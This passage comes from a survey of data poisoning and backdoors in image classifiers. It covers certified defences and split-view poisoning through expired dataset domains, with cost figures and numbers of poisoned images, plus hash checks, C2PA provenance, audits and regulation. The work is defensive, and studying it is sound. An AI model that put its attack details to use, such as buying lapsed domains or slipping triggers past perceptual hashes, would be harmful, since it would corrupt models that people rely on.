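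A unanimous vote is not possible with parts this small. ImageNet-1K has about 1,300 pictures of teapots, and if a fixed rule scatters them over 4,000 parts, only about 1,100 parts will contain at least one. A model trained from scratch without teapots will practically never vote "teapot". Increasing the number of parts does not help, because at most about 1,300 models can be trained on a teapot. The lead for "teapot" therefore cannot exceed about 1,300 votes, which guarantees the prediction against at most about 650 added images or 325 altered ones. On this dataset, no choice of k gives a guarantee against the 2,000-image attack.

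Real models do far worse than this ceiling. Wang and Feizi tried the method on all 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy was 52.53 per cent for a single model, 35.92 per cent for a vote of three models, and 18.29 per cent for a vote of 16, which can withstand at most eight additions.

Computing time was not the main obstacle. Wang and Feizi made the networks narrower as the number of parts grew, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model. Classifying the 50,000 test images took 119 seconds instead of 15.

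Better ways of splitting the data and voting improve these guarantees somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees from the same data by using each image to train several models. But there may not be much more to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poison that any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided the defender trains each model in the most data-efficient way. Progress would then have to come mainly from models that learn a task from fewer images.

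*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) offers a guarantee for few-shot classification, where a pretrained model learns new classes from a few labelled examples. With three poisoned examples, its method's certified accuracy was 96 per cent on CIFAR-FS and 92 per cent on Tiered-ImageNet, two standard few-shot datasets. Partition aggregation reached about 60 per cent on CIFAR-FS. On Tiered-ImageNet, the certified accuracy of the basic version of the paper's method fell to zero at the next larger number of poisoned examples. The guarantee covers only the few labelled examples, so it offers no protection if someone has poisoned the web images used for pretraining.

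### Attackers who can change only labels

Guarantees are much larger if the defender can trust the images and doubts only the labels. She can then learn features from the whole dataset without labels, and each of the k models needs only a few labelled images to learn the classes. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's version for this case was 89.02 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels.

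The proof assumes that changing one label can change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand and combines the results. On CIFAR-10, the predictions for half of the correctly classified images withstood 219 changed labels when the dataset was split into 10 parts, and 173 when it was split into 1,000. With a single model of another type trained on the whole dataset, some predictions withstood up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2 per cent of the total.

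These figures suggest that splitting the data into many parts can waste a model's robustness. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 for the typical image in 2020 with a different kind of model, so the figures are not a record on that measure. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones. Such guarantees would help against an annotator who relabels people in red hats, but not against someone who adds triggers to the images.

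### Including the trigger in the proof

Certified accuracy on ordinary pictures may not hold for pictures with a trigger. A sticker might hide part of a stop sign and reduce the votes for the correct label, even if all the training data is clean. Several recent methods therefore cover changes to both the training set and the test image in the same proof.

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train multiple models, each on a small random sample of the training set with random noise added to the images. They also add noise to the test image, then combine the models' predictions by vote. Most samples contain few poisoned images, and the noise makes an altered image harder to distinguish from the original.

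Suppose a sample contains s poisoned images, the attacker has changed each by a Euclidean length of at most ε, and the trigger changes the test image by at most ε as well. If the noise has standard deviation σ, let

d = ε√(s + 1)/σ

The attack can then change the probability of any one vote by at most 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 3, ε = 1 and σ = 2, d is 1 and the limit is 0.38. Let τ be the average of these limits over the possible values of s. A class keeps its lead if its share of the votes is more than 2τ above that of any other class. Rose and Oprea apply the same principle with sharper measures of the difference between the two distributions.

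In telling handwritten ones from sevens, the method still had a certified accuracy above 45 per cent when 2 per cent of the training set, about 260 images, was poisoned. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set, gave no useful guarantee beyond 0.5 per cent poisoning. But with only two classes, a program that always answered "one" would have a certified accuracy of about 50 per cent against any amount of poison, though unlike the vote it would be useless on clean data.

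The attacker in this test is also weak, because the labels stay correct and ε is 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the trigger can turn one black pixel white, but a grid of 30 black and white squares is far outside the limit. Guaranteeing against larger changes requires more noise, and at some point the models can no longer recognise the digits. The guarantees also require thousands of models (10,000 for the digits). They have a small chance of being wrong because Rose and Oprea estimate the vote shares from a finite number of models.

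*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a concept from privacy research. A differentially private training method adds randomness so that its results barely depend on any one person's data, which also limits the influence of a poisoned sample. For two datasets that differ by the permitted amount, the probabilities P and P′ of any outcome satisfy

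P ≤ e^ε P′ + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that measure how much information leaks. If a class wins with probability 0.9 on one dataset, and ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, its probability on the other is at least e^(−0.5) × 0.89, or about 0.54, so it still wins. The paper combines limits of this kind for training with limits for noise on the test image, and its method can also use partition aggregation for the training part. The experiments cover handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

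### Certifying training itself

All these methods require the defender to train in an unusual way, typically by training many models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead examines which weights an ordinary training run could have produced if someone had poisoned the data.

One method tracks a lower and an upper limit for every weight during training. Suppose a weight starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the permitted poisoning could produce any gradient from 2 to 3. After one step, the weight is between 0.7 and 0.8. The method then computes the range of gradients possible under any permitted poisoning and any weights within the current limits, updates the limits, and repeats until training ends. If every combination of weights within the final limits gives a picture the same label, no permitted attack could have changed that label.

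This method needs only one model, but its limits on the weights widen with each training step. The limits include many combinations of weights that no real attack could produce, so the method may fail to certify a safe prediction. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the guarantees become meaningless after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and researchers had tested the method only on small networks.

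Mixed-integer programming can avoid this looseness by describing the whole training run as a set of exact equations and searching for the worst attack. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims to provide the first general framework that certifies ordinary training this way without missing any safe predictions. The size of the search limits this approach. An earlier exact method for attacks that change labels, also based on mixed-integer programming, was practical only for a few hundred training images.

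### Whether a small guarantee helps

Defenders can reply that a guarantee is a minimum. The proof for partition aggregation assumes that one poisoned image is enough to control a model. Real attacks usually need more, so the method may still protect usefully against well over the certified number of poisoned images.

Wang and Feizi measured this on the reduced ImageNet with simple dirty-label backdoors, using two triggers, a black square of 16 by 16 pixels and a single black pixel. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for a single model and for a vote of 16.

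| Poisoned images | Square, one model | Square, 16 models | Pixel, one model | Pixel, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.27 | 22.51 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 95.04 | 83.50 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 384 | 98.27 | 97.25 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 1,281 | 99.49 | 99.00 | 67.36 | 0.35 |
| 3,843 | 99.76 | 99.61 | 80.89 | 2.13 |

The guarantee covers at most eight added images, but the vote also made a large difference with 32 poisoned images, and against the single-pixel backdoor it helped even with 3,843. Wang and Feizi explain that a backdoor usually becomes weaker when the dataset and the poison shrink in the same proportion. Splitting 32 poisoned images among 16 parts leaves two in each, which is often too few.

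With the black square, however, the attacker could overcome the vote by adding more images. A success rate of 70 per cent took 32 poisoned images against the single model and between 64 and 128 against the vote. Needing two to four times as many images is a real obstacle for someone who can only slip in a few by hand, but hardly for someone who controls a large source of images. The vote also lowers the defender's accuracy on clean images from 52.53 to 18.29 per cent, whether or not anyone attacks.

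The guarantees are also pessimistic in a way that matters for universal backdoors. They are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisoned images for each test picture, but a real attacker has to use one set for all of them. Suppose changing one picture's label requires poison in parts 1 to 10 of the training set, and changing another's requires it in parts 11 to 20. Each picture's guarantee covers only nine poisoned images, but an attacker who wants to change both labels needs 20. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a collective guarantee for partition aggregation, which is the smallest share of a group of test inputs that stays correct under one shared limit on poisoned images. It was developed for language models, but the calculation applies to any classifier.

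A universal backdoor might also be unusually sensitive to splitting the training data. If 2,000 poisoned images are spread over 16 parts, each part contains about 125, or one for every eight classes. Most of the models would be trained on no images with the trigger for "ambulance", so the attack would depend on transfer from other classes to a class with no poisoned images, a case that Schneider and colleagues did not test.

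## Why the origin of training images is hard to verify

On ordinary photographs, certified defences tolerate only a few poisoned images, and an attacker who controls part of the web may have thousands, so a defender would rather keep poisoned images out of the training set. She can ask of each downloaded image whether it is the file that the dataset's makers listed (its integrity), who made and changed it (its provenance), and whether it is harmless to train on.

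People often run these questions together. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, uses a definition of data integrity that includes provenance. But the answers can differ:

| Case | Same file as listed? | Origin known? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper shrinks its old pictures to save space | No | Yes | Yes |
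| An anonymous holiday photograph stays online unchanged | Yes | No | Yes |
| An attacker uploads poisoned pictures before the dataset's makers arrive | Yes | No | No |
| A photographer signs a poisoned picture that she made herself | Yes | Yes | No |

Defenders most need to know whether an image is harmless. Because a poisoned image can look like any other, most practical checks examine its integrity or provenance instead.

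### Datasets that are lists of addresses

LAION-5B, one of the largest public collections of captioned images, provides web addresses and descriptions rather than the images themselves. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), its makers searched an archive of web pages for images with descriptions, downloaded them, and used CLIP to compare each image with its description. They discarded the roughly 90 per cent of pairs that matched poorly, which left 5.85 billion. Anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the listed addresses.

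The images would take up several hundred terabytes and be expensive to store and distribute. Carlini and colleagues also mention copyright and privacy, since a dataset's makers may have no right to distribute other people's pictures. Smaller datasets have the same problem. *Theia* (2026) reports that Incidents1M, a labelled image dataset, is distributed as a list of web addresses because of copyright and bandwidth.

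Some dataset makers store the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers keep their own copies, which they can do because they believe the images are in the public domain. Everyone who downloads from such an archive gets the same files, but this approach excludes most images on the web.

An archive also preserves any poison present in the original at the time of copying. Carlini and colleagues studied this on Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit that is online when Wikipedia takes a snapshot stays in that copy permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of the English articles in a snapshot, an attack they call frontrunning poisoning. Datasets built from these snapshots consist of text, although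 some image datasets also list pictures from Wikipedia.

### How split-view poisoning works

Suppose a dataset pairs the web address of each image with a caption. The dataset's makers looked at the image that was at each address at the time. Someone who downloads the dataset two years later gets whatever is there now and trains on it with the original caption, even though nobody has checked that the two match. In split-view poisoning, an attacker deliberately changes the image at an address after the makers have looked at it.

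The attacker needs control of the address, and one way to get it is to register the domain after it expires. Domain holders pay for a limited period, and if they don't renew, someone else can register the name and control everything served under it. The dataset still contains the old addresses because makers rarely update such lists after publishing them.

An outsider cannot edit the captions, which are part of the published list, so this attacker is weaker than the one Carlini and Terzis assumed, who controls both the image and the caption. But the attacker can still choose an image to suit a fixed caption. Serving a picture of a dog under a caption about an apple has the same effect on training as giving the dog picture a wrong label. In the trial with 1,000 replaced images per target, Carlini and colleagues showed that replacing only the images was enough for targeted poisoning.

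The dataset makers' quality filter used CLIP to compare each caption with the original image, so a replacement image goes unchecked unless the downloader repeats the comparison. Repeating it should catch many crude mismatches, but probably not a correctly captioned photo of an apple with a faint trigger added.

Fixed captions would hinder an attacker less if they were planting a universal backdoor like that of Schneider and colleagues, because they could use images from almost any class. Nobody has yet tested such a backdoor on a web-scale dataset with captions.

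### How much an attacker could have controlled

Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in popular datasets had expired by August 2022 and estimated the share of each dataset that someone could have controlled for $1,000. The last column gives that share as a number of images.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
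| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% (190 images) |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% (2,600) |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% (200,000) |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% (750,000) |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% (230,000) |

In 2023, someone could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for 60 dollars, which comes to about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. Carlini and Terzis used 300 poisoned images in Conceptual Captions to plant a backdoor. If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the dataset, which is still uncertain, this attacker would have had far more than enough images to plant one.

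Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but a new one can have them too. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than 1,000 dollars. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the first websites on the list had disappeared by then.

The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker has taken over the addresses. To find out whether people were still downloading the ten datasets they studied, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They served no images, so nobody received anything harmful.

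The researchers' server received about 15 million requests a month, some from web crawlers and other visitors who were not downloading a dataset. They counted an internet address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and if these images made up at least half of its requests. For Conceptual Captions, this reduced the monthly count from 2,401 visitors to 64. Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

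That figure is probably too low, since a download spread over several IP addresses would not have counted. But nobody knows how many of the 800 downloads led to a trained model. People seldom downloaded the largest datasets whole, but they often used smaller collections drawn from them. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, so a poisoned URL in the larger list may also be in the smaller one.

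### Looking for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed hands since the dataset came out and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original files, they found one such domain with more than ten images. A company that trades in domain names had bought it and served an advertisement in place of every image. Using a stricter comparison, they found two more, but the owners of those domains had let the registration lapse and then renewed it.

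Nobody had kept the original image files for LAION-400M, only their CLIP vectors, so the researchers compared these with the vectors of the images they downloaded later. They counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity was below 0.99. By August 2022, nine months after the original release, about 183 million of the 408 million images had changed. The researchers examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

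This is decent evidence against a large and careless attack before late 2022, but weaker evidence against a small one. A replacement image that differed from the original only by a faint trigger might have kept a similarity above 0.99. The search would also have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain, or one who had owned the website from the start.

Newer studies mostly measure how many images are lost. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1 per cent of about 372 million images from DataComp, another web-scale list, could be downloaded. An image on an expired domain that nobody has taken over cannot be downloaded, so at most about 24 per cent of the images were on such domains. The true share may be far lower, because downloads also fail when a website has deleted the image or blocks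 automatic downloads. In the three 2023 datasets that Carlini and colleagues added to a later version of their paper, between 0.09 and 0.24 per cent of the data was on expired domains.

The reviewers who accepted that paper objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity protection. The researchers agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks it. The protection is old and simple, but people have good reasons for not using it.

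### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives a 256-bit code. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code.

The dataset's makers can therefore publish hᵢ = H(xᵢ) next to each address. Anyone who later downloads a file x′ᵢ from that address computes H(x′ᵢ) and discards the image if the hash doesn't match hᵢ. An attacker who takes over the address cannot make a different image pass this check. This stops split-view poisoning completely, as long as the makers are honest and computed the hashes from the images they originally saw.

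It also throws out a great many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of Conceptual Captions from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023:

| | Images |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| With an unchanged hash | 1.1 million |
| With a changed hash | 1.8 million |

Websites resize, crop and re-encode their images, or replace them with sharper versions, and each change alters the hash. A defender who required matching hashes would have kept only a third of the original dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) raises the same objection to hashes for LAION-2B.

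A changed hash is also poor evidence of an attack. If 300 of the 1.8 million changed images had been poisoned, a changed image picked at random would have had a one in 6,000 chance of being poisoned. A defender can discard all the changed images to be safe, but she learns almost nothing about whether anyone attacked her.

### Who uses hashes

At the time of the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two old face datasets, came with hashes of the image files. Neither had an official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found that only one per dataset checked the hashes. The one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate script.

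After Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of all ten datasets, six datasets began to offer SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-400M's makers kept their hashes optional too because, the researchers write, many people "prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

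A hash can show only that an image hasn't changed since the hash was computed. Nobody kept the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later copy and can't confirm that an image is the one LAION saw in 2021. If an attacker replaced the image before that copy was made, the hash would match the poisoned version.

Checking hashes can't reveal that an image was poisoned before it entered the dataset's list. An attacker can put altered pictures on a website and wait for the dataset's makers to collect them. If the pictures then stay unchanged, their hashes will match for everyone who downloads them later. Only examining the images themselves could help, using filters like those for finding poisoned training data, and such filters miss some attacks.

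### Hashes of something else

Some datasets include hashes that cannot be used to check whether an image has changed. LAION-5B's makers released a version with a hash of each entry's URL and caption text. If someone replaces the image at that URL, the hash stays the same.

COYO-700M has perceptual hashes, which are meant to stay the same when a picture changes only slightly. A simple kind shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than the average, which gives 64 bits. A resized or re-encoded copy usually has almost the same 64 bits, so the defender can keep most of the images that an ordinary hash would reject.

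However, small changes to an image barely affect its perceptual hash, and many triggers are small changes. IU's patterns are faint across the whole image, and a small patch in a corner covers only one or two of the 64 squares, so these images might pass without any effort by the attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that existing methods can also alter a completely different picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, and they conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning. The hashes may still help a downloader notice accidental changes, such as a page of advertising that has replaced a photograph.

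Another idea is to accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. Carlini and colleagues and the NSA both suggest this for web pages in general. This rule would exclude most photographs because they appear in only one place. Researchers have estimated that LAION-5B contains about 700 million duplicate images out of 5.85 billion, so even requiring two copies would probably discard most of the dataset.

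All these checks also assume that the list is genuine. Someone who broke into the makers' computers could publish the hashes of poisoned images, or give one victim a different list from everyone else. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of every entry, modelled on the logs that browsers use to check website certificates. A defender could use the log to check whether she had received the same list as other people, but not whether its images were harmless.

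### Signed records of origin

A hash does not record where an image came from. The best-known attempt to record this is the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Under this standard, a camera or editing program attaches a manifest to the image, which is a record of how and when the image was made or edited. The camera or program signs the manifest cryptographically and ties it to the image with a hash.

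In principle, such records could solve the problem of harmless changes. If a newspaper shrank a photograph and signed a record of the change, a downloader could accept the new file even though its hash had changed. An attacker who took over the newspaper's old domain would not have its signing key. But this works only if everyone who alters the image signs the change and the downloader knows whose signature to expect.

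A signature on an image is evidence only of who signed it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that a valid record doesn't prove that the content is true, and that trust in the record depends on trust in the signer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. An attacker who draws a trigger on a photograph can honestly sign the result and produce a valid record.

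A signature on an image file also may not cover the caption, which in LAION-5B comes from the web page rather than the file. A genuine signed photograph of a cat could therefore appear in the dataset with the caption "dog".

### Weaknesses in the C2PA standard

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the standard did not achieve its own security goals. The signed data contains no reference to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature. The standard also does not require validators, the programs that check the records, to check whether a certificate has been revoked. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after a photographer showed that he could make the camera sign an AI-generated image. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported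 it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

For training data, the revoked certificates are the more serious problem, because an attacker with a compromised key could pass off poisoned images as camera originals. A false timestamp could make a replacement image look older than the dataset. Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location data in a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating its signature, because the standard lets manufacturers leave that data unprotected. Such a change would hardly matter to someone training a classifier on the pixels, though it would matter to a journalist.

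Signed records can also become invalid even when the file has not changed. One image from an Arizona state pilot project passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, and datasets often stay in use for longer than a year. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the January 2026 version of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their concerns. One of the researchers works at the NSA, which had recommended these records for tracking data provenance in its guidance the previous year.

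### How many images keep a record

Hardly any images on the web have a C2PA record. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) checks images from major news publishers every month. In the check of 1 November 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found C2PA records on about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54 per cent) from 477 sites.

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists 15 images with a record among the 6,845 in the July run. Thirteen of the records were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one belonged to an image that had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes the file. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website. The certificates on the others belonged to OpenAI, Adobe and Canva, so they presumably identify the software that produced the file, not the person who used it.

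In IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), 89.3 per cent of the images checked in September had no embedded metadata. Publishers and delivery networks often strip it to make files smaller. The figures cover one lead photograph per article, and news sites may not be typical of the web, but lead photographs are more likely than most pictures to keep their metadata.

The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the C2PA standard, cites the Pixel 10 phone as a sign of progress in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. More new photographs will probably start out with a provenance record, but many will lose it before they appear on a web page. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record. Older photographs never had one. The same work dates the first consumer camera with C2PA to October 2023, two years after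 LAION-400M was released.

Almost all images lack a signed record of their origin, so a missing record is no reason for suspicion. If an attacker replaces a signed photograph with an unsigned one, the missing record won't make the replacement stand out. If the web resembled IPTC's sample, a defender who accepted only images with a record would keep about 2.2 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images.

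### Auditing a dataset

Investigators can also inspect a dataset's images directly. The best-known case is LAION-5B, in which they found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and in 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the original release is no longer available and that many of its images have since disappeared from the web.

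This shows that an audit can find harmful material in billions of images and get it removed, but by then the dataset had been public for some time. The auditors also knew what kind of material they were looking for, whereas someone auditing for backdoors doesn't know the trigger, and the poisoned images may be ordinary photographs with faint noise. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside data and models it uses.

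An audit of a list of image addresses also covers only the images that were there on the day of the audit. Without hashes, someone who downloads the images later cannot tell whether they are the ones that passed. An audit with hashes is much more useful than either alone, because the hashes identify the exact files the auditors approved.

### Proving what a model was trained on

A company that publishes a model may say that it trained the model on a particular dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) studies how the company could prove this to someone else, and calls any method for doing so a proof of training data.

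One test of a company's claims about its training data relies on the fact that a model temporarily overfits to data it has just seen. If the company provides copies of the model saved during training, a verifier can check whether the loss on a particular image was unusually low soon after the company claims to have used it. The company also commits to its random seed in advance, so that it cannot later choose random numbers that fit its claims. In experiments, these procedures caught a wide variety of false claims, including all attacks known from earlier work on proving how a model was trained.

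The overfitting test shows whether a listed image was in the training data. It would not by itself reveal a poisoned image that the company left off its list, because the verifier would not have that image to test. The committed seed should help against the white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the company replaces random vectors with ones that only look random. If a public procedure had to generate the vectors from a seed fixed in advance, the company could no longer pick them freely.

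Other researchers use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a commitment to its dataset, a short code that hides the data but prevents the company from changing it later. It then proves that training on the committed data produced the committed model. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes two such systems, Kaizen and ZkAudit. With ZkAudit, an auditor can also request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as whether every image's hash appears in a public list.

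These proofs take a lot of computation because they have to cover every step of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says that gradients, the state of the training algorithm and random sampling make the proof much larger than one for a single prediction. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that until very recently people considered such proofs impractical for large networks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes the work as early formal definitions and prototypes.

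Even a perfect proof that took little compute to produce would establish only that the company used the data it committed to. If that data contained 2,000 images with the triggers of Schneider and colleagues, the company could honestly prove that it had trained the model on all of them. The proof would stop a dishonest trainer like the one in BadNets from adding poisoned images to a dataset the customer had supplied, but it wouldn't stop an outsider from poisoning images before the company downloaded them. If a customer later found poison in a dataset, they could still use the proof to work out which models were affected.

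### What the official guidance recommends

The NSA's May 2025 guidance describes split-view poisoning by name and repeats the $60 figure. The agency asks dataset makers to publish a hash for every file, download the images again periodically, and remove or review any that have changed. It asks users to check the hashes and discard files that don't match. It advises organisations that cannot examine web-crawled data properly not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

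This advice is sound, but the document does not say how many harmless images the hash check would remove. It also recommends that users obtain formal certification that datasets and models are free of known compromised data. Such a certificate would make suppliers keep records and look for problems, but it would not rule out new backdoors, because it covers only known compromised data.

Two other pieces of advice in the guidance are poorly suited to backdoors. The first is to add more clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples. This should work against attacks such as Nightshade, whose poisoned images have to compete with clean pictures of the same subject, but it barely weakened the 300-image backdoor of Carlini and Terzis. The second is to treat an abrupt change in a system's performance as a sign of an attack, but a backdoor need not cause one until someone uses the trigger.

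### What EU law requires

Unlike the guidance, which is voluntary, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. Article 10 also requires them to consider where their data came from and how it was collected. The Act leaves the choice of measures to providers and technical standards, and does not specifically require hashes or signed records.

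These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Many image classifiers will never be covered by these rules, because the Act counts a system as high-risk only if it serves certain purposes, such as some kinds of biometric identification, or is a safety component of certain products.

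Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. A customer could learn from a summary that a model's training data included LAION-400M, and that the model may therefore have been exposed to split-view poisoning. To find out whether it was, she would need to know when the provider downloaded the images and whether it checked their hashes. The Act does not require the provider to publish the individual files or their hashes.
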